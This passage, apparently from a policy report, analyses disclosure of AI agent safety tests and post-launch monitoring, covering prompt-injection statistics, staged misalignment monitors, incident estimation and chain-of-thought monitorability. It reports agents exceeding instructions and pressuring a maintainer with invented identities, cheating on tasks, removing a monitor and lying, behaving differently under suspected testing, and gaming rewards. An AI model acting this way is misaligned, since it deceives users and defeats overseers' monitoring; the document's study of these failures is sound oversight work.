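Real attack attempts are seldom independent. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives results for an Anthropic model on a benchmark of 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. The attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. If the attempts were independent, the 15-attempt rate would be about 3%. The lower figure makes sense if the model has a few weak spots and is solid elsewhere, because an attacker who fails once is probably attacking a solid part and will fail again.

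Persistence can also help the attacker more than the formula predicts. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker could rephrase a refused request or build up to it gradually. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that the success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% with single messages to 24.7% with conversations. The ranking of the models also changed, and Amazon's Nova Micro did better in conversations than with single messages. Switching on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of conversational attacks from 88.3% to 43.5%, so someone who knows only that a company tested "Grok 4.1 Fast" doesn't know which figure applies.

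Averages across many attacks can hide one very effective attack. OpenAI describes an injection, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that worked half the time in testing when the user made a particular request about their email. An attacker who finds such an injection will use it repeatedly and ignore the thousands of weaker attacks in a benchmark. Companies should therefore report their worst result as well as their average. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, takes another approach and ranks four models by the estimated amount an attacker would have to spend to defeat their safeguards reliably. The estimates differ more than a hundredfold.

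### Results with and without guardrails

A *pre-mitigation* result describes a model before its developer adds safeguards, and a *post-mitigation* result describes it afterward. Either result can mislead on its own. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that companies should publish both, because regulators need to know how dangerous a model could be and how well the safeguards contain it.

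Suppose attacks using hidden instructions succeed against two AI travel agents 1% of the time with all guardrails on. Without filters, they succeed 2% of the time against the first agent and 40% against the second. The post-mitigation results are identical, but the second agent is much more vulnerable if attackers learn to get past the filters. A customer might reasonably trust the first agent with a credit card but not the second. Publishing only the 40% would also mislead, because it would make a well-guarded product look unsafe.

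Results without guardrails matter even though ordinary customers never use the unguarded version, because guardrails don't always stay on. OpenAI planned to give vetted customers in fields such as biodefence a less restricted version of ChatGPT agent, and government testers often work with filters disabled. Attackers also try to get around whatever guardrails remain. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) asked Google DeepMind to publish results without guardrails because they come closer to a model's true abilities. The worry that such results help attackers is a reason to withhold the methods of attack more than the rates.

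*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* reviewed leading developers' disclosures and found that, as of early 2025, they rarely evaluated models both before and after mitigation. An accompanying article, *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, illustrates the danger with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was both highly capable and quite willing to comply with dangerous requests. The article presents this as a demonstration of the method, not a formal safety evaluation, but testing only ability or only willingness would have missed the combination.

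"Before mitigation" can mean several things. OpenAI measured the agent's biological knowledge on a "helpful-only" version, which had no training to refuse. The injection scores came from a version that had training against injections but ran without the filters. That version was partly mitigated, so a reader who takes the 67% as the agent's vulnerability without any protections will underestimate how much the training helped. A company should say which protections were active for each figure.

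Anthropic's browser test of Claude Opus 5 comes closer to what readers need. The Space Lab reports that attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time without the extra safeguards and in none of 129 scenarios with them. By the formula above, the true success rate with the safeguards could still be as high as 2.3%. But the result is good evidence that the safeguards helped, because if each scenario had still carried a 3.70% risk, the chance of no successes would have been less than 1%.

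### Outside testers and later fixes

An outside tester who finds nothing may have had too little time or access to find anything. Two outside groups tried to get past ChatGPT agent's biological safeguards. FAR.AI spent 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found seven "universal" attacks, which work across many kinds of forbidden request. The Institute could read OpenAI's policy text and the reasoning of its filters, which an ordinary attacker can't see. It also worked over four rounds, partly on earlier versions, so the comparison isn't exact, but better access probably explains some of the difference. For prompt injection, OpenAI wrote only that several cybersecurity organizations had tested the agent, without giving their hours or the number of attacks that worked.

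Readers can easily confuse which group did which tests. VentureBeat mistakenly reported that 16 PhD security researchers had 40 hours to test ChatGPT agent and found seven universal exploits. The 16 people had doctorates relevant to biosafety, FAR.AI did the 40 hours of testing, and UK AISI found the seven exploits. A short table of each group's hours, access and findings would have made this mistake much less likely.

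An outside evaluator's independence depends partly on whether it controls its own write-up. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes one developer that let outside evaluators publish their findings only after it had reviewed and possibly redacted them. OpenAI asked outside assessors of its open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, to review its methods and results instead of running tests, because repeating the work would have taken too many resources. Such a review is a sensible way to catch a badly designed test, but a company should not describe it as independent replication.

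Developers fix the flaws that testers find, so the product on sale differs from the one tested. OpenAI patched all seven of UK AISI's attacks and promised the Institute the updated system for further testing, but patches for known attacks are weak evidence that a system will resist new ones. Versions can also change by accident. While the biosecurity group SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the product began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of carrying out long chains of research, and some of its scores fell below those of the older o3 model. Those scores may reflect a fault that disappeared before launch. Changes also continue after release. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes automated attacks that OpenAI runs against its browser agent to find and patch weaknesses. Prompt injection scores therefore go out of date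 quickly, and customers need a date and version number to tell whether a score applies to the product they can use.

### Independent tests that anyone can read

Customers can't compare companies' scores if each company chooses its own attacks. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which puts different developers' models through the same tests. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan's researchers write the benchmarks, run new releases on them and promise to publish every result, which would prevent the selective reporting that makes a company's own good results hard to interpret. They keep the test items private so that developers can't train models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the items for flaws.

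Test results vary widely between models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that injections compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Another benchmark measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Small differences between models mean little on this benchmark because it has only 25 scenarios, but the gap between these two is large.

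Gray Swan also runs public competitions to collect new attacks. In one from November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts against 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Of the participants, 1,179 (26%) succeeded at least once. A report could give either percentage as the attack success rate.

Gray Swan says that it pays for the public tests itself and controls the findings, but it also has commercial interests in the field. Its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers evaluations to the developers whose models Gray Swan ranks, with findings they can cite in their model cards. Gray Swan also developed 12 further benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's model still came last on prompt injection, which is some evidence against favouritism. A fuller disclosure would state how much of Gray Swan's income comes from the companies in its tables.

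A different weakness of government tests is that they often examine conditions no customer will encounter. In July 2026 UK AISI gave seven models the task of hacking a simulated network to retrieve protected data. Its August *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

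Ten runs in 122 is 8%, but the rate differed greatly between models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that its model Mythos 5 was responsible in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible in one of 35. The other five models did nothing of the kind in the remaining 44 runs, but even if they all shared one failure rate, it could still be as high as 7%. The runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

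The 21% is not an estimate of how often a customer's agent will attack strangers, because the Institute deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had also misconfigured some of the tasks, so that agents believed they could not succeed without exceeding their instructions. The Institute says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Experts disagreed about the result. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who thought that talk of agents "going rogue" hid the decisions of the people who had equipped them and asked them to hack. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, took the result very seriously because similar behaviour had appeared in several developers' models despite strong commercial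 reasons to prevent it. Both points can be right, because the permissive set-up helps explain why the behaviour appeared, but some agents exceeded their instructions even when the intended solution was available.

An earlier set of UK AISI tests shows why the number of runs matters when ranking models. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs of cybersecurity tasks, or 14.1%. With that many runs, chance alone could put the measured rate anywhere from roughly 11% to 17%. The rates for GPT-5.5 (11.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (12.6%) both fall within that range, so these figures alone don't show that either newer model cheats less. The Institute also warned that the true rates may be higher, because the automated monitor could have missed some cases.

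### Models that suspect a test

Test results are a less reliable guide to real use if the model detects signs that it is being tested. Newer models are better at detecting artificial details, such as inconsistent replies from a tool, so OpenAI warns that a test that seemed realistic to one generation may seem artificial to the next. A clean result may then reflect how the model behaves when it detects that it is being checked. Monitoring agents in real use may not fully make up for this. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

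An OpenAI study of November 2026 found that six models all respected warnings less often in a test than in similar real programming sessions, the opposite of the obvious fear that models behave better in tests. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real sessions. The models' guesses about the purpose of the test help explain the gap. When they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting injected instructions, and so perhaps that they should ignore the warning, they succeeded 22.8% of the time. The test and real sessions were only approximately matched. OpenAI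 says that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test was still of some use for comparing models even though its absolute figures were wrong.

Companies should therefore report how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behavior, as well as how often the suspicion occurs. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the system card for Mythos 5.2 on this point. Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, but said almost nothing about whether the choices became safer or more dangerous.

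Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has reasoned that nothing is real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they recreated the UK AISI incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

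### What a company should disclose

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, sets a reasonable standard, which is that evaluators should share enough information for people to understand the results, trust them and use them responsibly. For an agent that handles money or private data, the facts below are a minimum. A company can provide all of them without publishing the wording of any attack.

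| What to disclose | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the model, its settings, tools and permissions, and the test dates | A different setting or tool can change the result severalfold, and updates make old results obsolete. |
| The tasks, and what counted as a failure | Readers need to judge whether the test resembles their own use. |
| The number of trials and failures behind each percentage | "100%" might mean eight trials or 8,000. |
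| Attack success per attempt and after repeated attempts, with the worst result as well as the average | Real attackers persist, and they reuse whatever works. |
| How long attackers had, and whether they could adapt to the defences | Failure by a hurried attacker is weak evidence of safety. |
| Results with and without the main guardrails, naming those that were active | Otherwise nobody can tell how much depends on a filter that might fail. |
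| What the complete set of guardrails misses, and how much harmless activity it blocks | Separate scores don't add up to a score for the product, and users may switch off a guardrail that gets in their way. |
| Each outside tester's hours, access, payment and right to publish | These show how likely the tester was to find a problem and report it. |
| Serious failures, the changes made in response, and whether anyone repeated the test | A fix that nobody has retested is only a promise. |
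| Every safety test run on the release version, including those where it did worse than its predecessor | A selection of good results can make an unsafe agent look safe. |
| How often the model suspected a test, and how its behaviour changed when it did | The score may overstate or understate failures in real use. |
| The result that would have delayed the launch | Without a threshold set in advance, a company can describe almost any score as acceptable. |

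The last item is easy to provide but uncommon. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticizes developers for publishing test results without explaining how the results support the conclusion that a model is safe, or what would change the developers' minds. The travel company could address this in one sentence by announcing before the tests that it will not launch if the agent makes more than one unapproved payment in 3,000 trial bookings.

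## Records of monitoring after launch

Suppose the travel agent passes its 3,000 trial bookings and goes on sale. The testers knew the right dates and prices for the trials, but nobody has established them in advance for real trips, so the company has to work out from the agent's activity when something has gone wrong. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drawing on three workshops and 87 papers. They found wide agreement that monitoring is necessary but few trusted standards for doing it. Correct answers to check a system against are often late, expensive or missing. One workshop participant expected only unhappy users to answer pop-up surveys.

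Rao and colleagues distinguish six things a company might monitor: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with it, whether it resists attack and misuse, whether it complies with laws and policies, and how it affects society. A company that says it monitors its agent could mean any of these. The travel company, for example, might know about every server outage but not know how often the agent books the wrong night.

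### From a log to a stopped agent

Monitoring starts with a log of each trip, in which the travel company can record the customer's request, the pages the agent opened, the tools it used, any reasoning the model wrote down, the customer's approvals and the final booking. If the log leaves out the pages, the company may later be unable to tell whether the agent misread a calendar or followed a hidden instruction. The model's developer usually sees less than the travel company. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot reliably group separate requests from a business customer's agent into one session. Anthropic may therefore see a payment request without learning that the customer asked for a refund.

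Nobody can read a million sessions, so software has to choose which ones people should examine. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that does this in stages. It mainly watches agents that OpenAI trains, tests and uses itself, and covers only part of customers' use, but a travel company could follow the same steps. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, small classifiers first check the model's internal activity for worrying patterns. OpenAI sets them to flag too much rather than too little. Another model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If that review still finds signs of a problem, an investigating agent reconstructs the whole sequence of events and can run code in an isolated environment to check what happened. For the most advanced training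 runs and OpenAI's internal coding agents, the system skips the classifiers and starts with the reviewing model.

The stages keep costs down because only suspicious cases reach the expensive checks. Even so, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

The travel company can prevent a mistaken payment by checking it before it goes through, but a check that evening can only lead to a refund. Checking each step separately may also miss a problem that only appears across the whole sequence. Looking up a passport number, opening a guesthouse's contact form and sending a message are all ordinary steps for a travel agent, but together they could leak the number. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows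 the whole task for this reason. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the agent continue.

For its own training and testing, OpenAI alerts staff instead. It aims to do so within 30 minutes of its system detecting something worrying. The most urgent alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a sensible default, because staff stop the agent if they are still unsure. But neither limit covers the time before detection. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards reviewing its most advanced training runs and internal coding agents at least every 30 minutes. An agent subject to all three limits could therefore keep working for up to 90 minutes after a harmful act, even if the next review caught it.

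After stopping its agent, the travel company would still have to block the agent's access to the saved card, tell the customer what happened, and contact the hotel before the cancellation deadline. A monitoring record that ends when the agent stops leaves out these steps, which matter most to the customer.

### Why 40 incidents can mean 400

Suppose the travel company reports 40 confirmed incidents in a year. It monitored 20% of the agent's activity, chosen to be representative of the whole, and its monitors caught half of the incidents in that part. If *N* is the true number of incidents, *c* the share of activity monitored and *d* the share of incidents caught there, the company should expect to confirm *N* × *c* × *d* of them. The estimate of the true number is therefore

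*N* = 40 / (0.20 × 0.50) = 400.

A rival with better monitoring can report more incidents and still be safer:

| | Travel company | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in the year | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share monitored | 20% | 90% |
| Share of incidents caught there | 50% | 80% |
| Confirmed incidents | 40 | 144 |
| Estimated incidents in all | 400 | 200 |
| Estimated incidents per 10,000 sessions | 4 | 2 |

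A newspaper comparing only the confirmed incidents would call the rival's agent more than three times as dangerous, even though it fails half as often. The travel company could also improve its published record by monitoring less. If it halved its coverage to 10%, it would expect to confirm 20 incidents, even though the agent hadn't changed. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that companies have little incentive to report incidents, and publishing only a count makes this worse by penalising the companies that monitor most closely.

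Readers therefore need to know how much activity a count covers. If the rival had handled only 100,000 sessions, its 200 incidents would mean 20 per 10,000, five times the travel company's rate. Readers also need to know how the company chose what to monitor. If the travel company watched the riskiest fifth of its sessions instead of a representative fifth, and 80% of all incidents happened there, the 40 confirmed incidents would imply only 100 in total.

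The detection rate is harder to obtain, because a company doesn't know what it missed. One way to estimate it is to examine a random sample of the sessions that raised no alarm. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report, notes that OpenAI takes a random 5% of the activity its classifiers clear and sends it to the next stage of review anyway, because it is still evaluating whether they catch unfamiliar problems. Suppose the travel company's reviewers check 5% of the monitored sessions that raised no alarm and find two incidents. That implies about 40 missed incidents alongside the 40 caught, which gives the detection rate of 50%. But with only two incidents found, sampling error alone means the number missed could be anywhere from about 5 to 145, and the yearly total from roughly 220 to 920. Readers can make these estimates only if the company publishes the sample size and what reviewers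 found. The reviewers may also overlook incidents, which would make the true total higher still.

Replaying known failures is another way to test a monitor. Diario TI reports that OpenAI replayed the agent behaviour from a serious incident in July 2026, and that its current monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment. This is useful evidence that the improvements work on that kind of failure, but much weaker evidence that they work on new kinds, as with patches for known attacks.

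False alarms affect the count too. Suppose the travel company's monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions. The 200,000 monitored sessions contain about 80 incidents, and the monitor catches 40 of them, but it also raises about 2,000 false alarms. Only one alert in 51 is real. If the staff have time to read only half of the alerts, they will confirm about 20 incidents, and the record will look twice as good as if they had read them all. The company should therefore publish how many alerts it received, how many a person reviewed and how many turned out to be real.

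The company also has to say what it counts as an incident and how serious each one was. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* reports that in October 2026 NIST and two US security agencies defined a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight an operator has set. The agencies wrote this definition for training and testing. Under it, getting around the payment approval step could count as an incident, but booking the wrong night by mistake would not. Travellers care about both kinds of failure, so the record should include both. It should not combine them into a single total, because 39 wrong dates and one leaked file of passport numbers are much worse than 40 wrong dates.

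Response times are most useful when the company separately reports how long it took for the agent's act to trigger an alert, for the alert to reach a person, and for that person to stop the agent or warn the customer. An average over all alerts can hide the slow cases, so the company should give the slowest times for serious incidents. What counts as fast depends on the agent. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the median stretch of uninterrupted work lasts about 45 seconds. An alert that arrives after 30 minutes might be in time to stop a research agent that works all day, but an agent that books travel would have finished the booking long before.

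### What developers have published from real use

Anthropic's February 2026 study is one of the more detailed public accounts of agents in use. It examined 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message) made by agents that businesses had built on Anthropic's models. It also examined about 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, where it could follow a task from start to finish. Claude classified the data, rating each tool call for risk and autonomy from 1 to 10.

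Most of the activity looked fairly safe. About 80% of the tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. About 8,000 calls, or 0.8% of the sample, seemed irreversible, and the study does not report how many of them were mistakes. The figure for human involvement is probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified a person's involvement where there was none. People had some part in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on the most complex.

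In the Claude Code data, new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and in over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way. That would be consistent with calibrated trust, although Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks and that the product's default settings push beginners towards approving every step. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using the agent before their 750th session, which would leave the more satisfied users in the data.

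Anthropic also reports that it could not tell whether some of the riskiest actions in the study were real or part of security tests, or see whether a person reviewed an agent's work after it left Anthropic's systems. Long tasks with many tool calls are over-represented. In a later study, Anthropic used about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people to examine whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through technical work. Both studies are mainly about how people use agents, but someone deciding whether to let an agent pay for hotels would also want to know how often agents cause harm.

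OpenAI's July 2026 account of its long-running model describes particular failures but gives few figures. The failures occurred during limited use inside the company and led OpenAI to pause access and build the monitor that follows whole tasks. OpenAI then replayed "a small set" of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions and that the ones they missed were minor, but it doesn't give the number of replays, the share caught or the number of false alarms. OpenAI also writes that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it began restoring access. Readers can't tell how reassuring that is without knowing the volume of use and the monitor's detection rate.

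OpenAI has been more specific about coverage. In August 2026 it disclosed that its earlier monitoring had not covered all training and use involving tools. Diario TI reports that by late October OpenAI monitored every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, plus all internal use of its coding agent Codex. An outsider could use these statements to fill in part of the incident calculation for OpenAI's own use of its agents. A travel company's customers would need the same figures for the company's use of agents.

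Such disclosures are unusual. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that developers tended to publish their evaluations of models' abilities and risks, but that the use and effects of models after release were among the subjects they disclosed least about. This difference is understandable, because a company can finish a test before it publishes the result, whereas publishing a monitoring record commits it to reporting whatever happens next.

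### Disclosing how far a model's reasoning can be monitored

Many monitors rely on a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works on a task. The travel agent's actions might show only that it cancelled a hotel, while its reasoning shows that it misread the customer's budget. This evidence is becoming less useful in some new models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Google DeepMind reported a milder problem with Gemini 4 Argon, whose reasoning remained legible. A monitor that reads the chain of thought may therefore miss more after a change of model, even if the monitor stays the same.

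Davies and Bearman propose that developers report five indicators in the system cards they already publish, so new figures would appear with each major model release.

| Indicator | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Outside access | The raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's architecture, shown to qualified outsiders such as evaluators and governments |
| Naturalness | An average score for how easily a person can follow the reasoning, from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy), for different kinds of task |
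| Faithfulness | Results from several tests of whether the text reflects the computation that produced the answer |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviours in standard tests that the monitoring system misses |
| Uplift | How well a monitor performs with the agent's actions only, its reasoning only, and both |

Davies and Bearman chose these five indicators from 21 candidates, which they scored for informativeness, ease of checking and other qualities, and they consulted about ten researchers on the result. The selection therefore rests more on informed judgement than on evidence that these five best predict failures. The proposal is still practical, because each indicator has been reported by at least one of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though none of them reports all five. Developers have reasons to keep raw reasoning private, since competitors could train models on it and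 it can contain dangerous information, so Davies and Bearman would let only qualified outsiders see it.

The indicators have to be read together. Suppose a monitor catches 60 of 100 harmful test cases from actions alone and 85 when it can also read the reasoning, an uplift of 25 points. If the uplift later falls to 5 points, the reasoning may have become less informative, so that the monitor still catches 60 cases from actions alone but only 65 with the reasoning. Or monitoring of actions may have improved, so that the monitor catches 80 cases without the reasoning and 85 with it. With the reasoning, the monitor misses 35 harmful cases in the first scenario and 15 in the second.

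Whether the monitor covers all the relevant activity is important, but Davies and Bearman leave it out of scope. Their detection indicator can supply an estimate of *d* in the incident calculation, but not *c*. They ask developers to explain how the tested monitor differs from the one in use. Without that explanation, a test result might not be a fair estimate of *d* either.

Publishing a score also gives a company a reason to raise the score itself. Participants in the NIST workshops worried about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people are under pressure to improve it. If a developer trained a model directly to score well on naturalness, the model might produce clear prose that reveals no more about what it is doing. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in a model's reasoning during training can lead it to hide bad intentions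 without changing its behaviour. The monitor would then become less useful even as the score improved.

To reduce this danger, they specify what developers should disclose but not which tests to use. That makes it harder to train for a known test and leaves room for better methods, but it also lets each developer choose a test that makes its own model look good, and it makes companies difficult to compare. They recommend that evaluators working inside each company, or an independent organisation, repeat their audit with deeper access, which would partly solve these problems. Developers could also help by stating whether they used an indicator, or anything closely resembling it, as a training target.

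Reporting only at major releases seems too infrequent for a product that changes every few weeks. The travel company might switch to a cheaper monitor in March, and its developer's next system card might not appear until September. A better rule would require new figures whenever the model or the monitor changes substantially. Publication may also influence companies less than its supporters hope. OpenAI's disclosure about GPT-6 Astra drew considerable scrutiny, but the company released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman conclude that damage to reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

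### Privacy and aggregated reports

The travel company's logs are full of personal data, and Rao and colleagues describe the obstacles to sharing it. A company may have no legal right to share the data without consent, and its contracts with business customers may forbid it. Even with names removed, the times and details of an agent's actions can sometimes help someone identify the user.

This is a strong objection to publishing logs, but it hardly applies to the figures that make an incident count meaningful: the number of sessions, the share monitored, the detection rate, the false alarms and the response times. These describe the company's monitoring as a whole rather than any traveller, so a company that withholds them needs a reason other than its customers' privacy.

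Descriptions of what agents did are more sensitive, but aggregating them can protect people. In Anthropic's study, Claude classified individual tool calls and software grouped similar ones. The system then left out any group that had too few calls or came from too few customers. Readers can learn that some agents retrieve patients' medical records without learning anything about a particular patient or clinic.

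This protection makes the results less accurate, because Anthropic's researchers could not read the underlying data themselves. They compared Claude's classifications with internal data where possible, but some mistakes probably remain. Totals can also reveal more than a company intends. If the travel company had only two business customers and published their combined number of failures, each customer could subtract its own failures and learn the other's.

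The most serious limit is that aggregation removes rare events, and the worst incidents are often rare. If the travel company published only problems that affected at least 20 customers, its report would include the agent's trouble with flights that land after midnight but omit a leak of three customers' passport numbers. Serious incidents therefore need a separate report, however few customers they affect. To avoid identifying the three travellers, the company could give the month instead of the exact time, and the type of site instead of the hotel's name. If those details could still identify them, it could publish only the severity and the response time and show the rest to an auditor.

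## Use of agents' data in training

The logs that help the travel company find wrong bookings can also help train its agent's next model. Customers then have reason to worry that their personal data may end up in the model and that the training may change how the agent behaves. How serious either problem is depends on which part of the record the company uses.

### Four routes from use to training

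The most direct way to use agents' data is to train a model on whole transcripts, so that it learns to do a task as the agent did. The transcript of a good booking shows which pages to open, in what order, and when to ask the customer. This method also exposes more personal data than any other, because the model is trained on every passport number and email that the company hasn't removed. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models can memorise personal data and later repeat it.

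A company can also use customers' ratings, usually a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *reinforcement learning*, software scores a model's responses and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. Ratings can supply part of that score.

A company can reward the model when a task succeeds and penalise it when the task fails, instead of asking for ratings. Cursor, a maker of programming software, does something close to this with its coding agent, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor turns users' responses to the agent's work into rewards and can release a retrained version as often as every five hours. In a comparison test, the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and the rate of dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Users supply this evidence by working as usual, so they may not realise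 they are helping to train the agent.

Finally, companies train their safeguards on flagged incidents. For example, a company can train a filter for hidden instructions on the hotel pages that fooled the agent. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gives better detection of scams and abuse as one reason for using customers' data. Many customers would welcome that, but incident files may be the most sensitive ones a company holds, and a privacy setting doesn't always cover them. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) notes that Anthropic may still process some content from users who opt out. Scripps News' *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* reports that Google can likewise train on a Gemini conversation if the user submits feedback, even with the main setting off.

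### How GPT-4o came to flatter its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The case involved a chatbot rather than an agent, but it shows in unusual detail how user feedback can change a model.

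OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. This and several other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

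Before launch, OpenAI ran its standard tests and gave the update to a small number of users. The behaviour tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. But the trial measured their approval partly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to training. A model trained to win approval will tend to get good ratings even if its advice is bad. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the test and trial results were positive.

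OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, and it later conceded that its release notes contained too little information. In its first post about the problem, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin", but he was delighted with the fuller account of 2 May, which he compared to a good engineering report on a service failure. In that account OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let testers' doubts block a launch, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Outsiders could learn from the account but had no way to check it, and it gave no figures for how much more often the model had flattered people or how heavily the ratings had counted.

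The travel company could easily repeat this mistake. Customers might rate a trip when they book it, weeks before they discover that the hotel is next to a building site. An agent trained on those ratings could learn to praise every hotel.

### Scores that improve more than the agent

Rewarding results instead of approval should help, and Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test. If a model finds a way to cheat, users who need the work done will notice, and Cursor can treat the attempt as a bug report. Their examples show that this takes some vigilance. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer used a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Cursor noticed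 the fall in edits through monitoring and changed the reward. Until Cursor fixed the tool-call problem, a success rate calculated from the same records would have overstated Composer's performance, because the records excluded some of its failures.

Training an agent on test material can raise its score without improving its resistance to new attacks. Suppose an agent resists 80% of prompt injections it has never met, and the company tests it on 200 attacks, 150 of which were in its training data. If the agent resists all 150 familiar attacks and 40 of the 50 new ones, it scores 95%, although it still resists only 80% of new attacks. A company can cause this by accident if it stores test sessions alongside ordinary ones and later trains on both.

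Training on a monitor's alerts can distort the count of incidents in real use. The travel company confirmed 40 incidents when it monitored 20% of activity and caught half of the incidents there, which implied 400 in all. Suppose it then penalises the model for every session the monitor flags. The true number falls to 300, but most of the remaining incidents are of kinds the monitor misses, so it now catches only 20% of them. The company should expect to confirm

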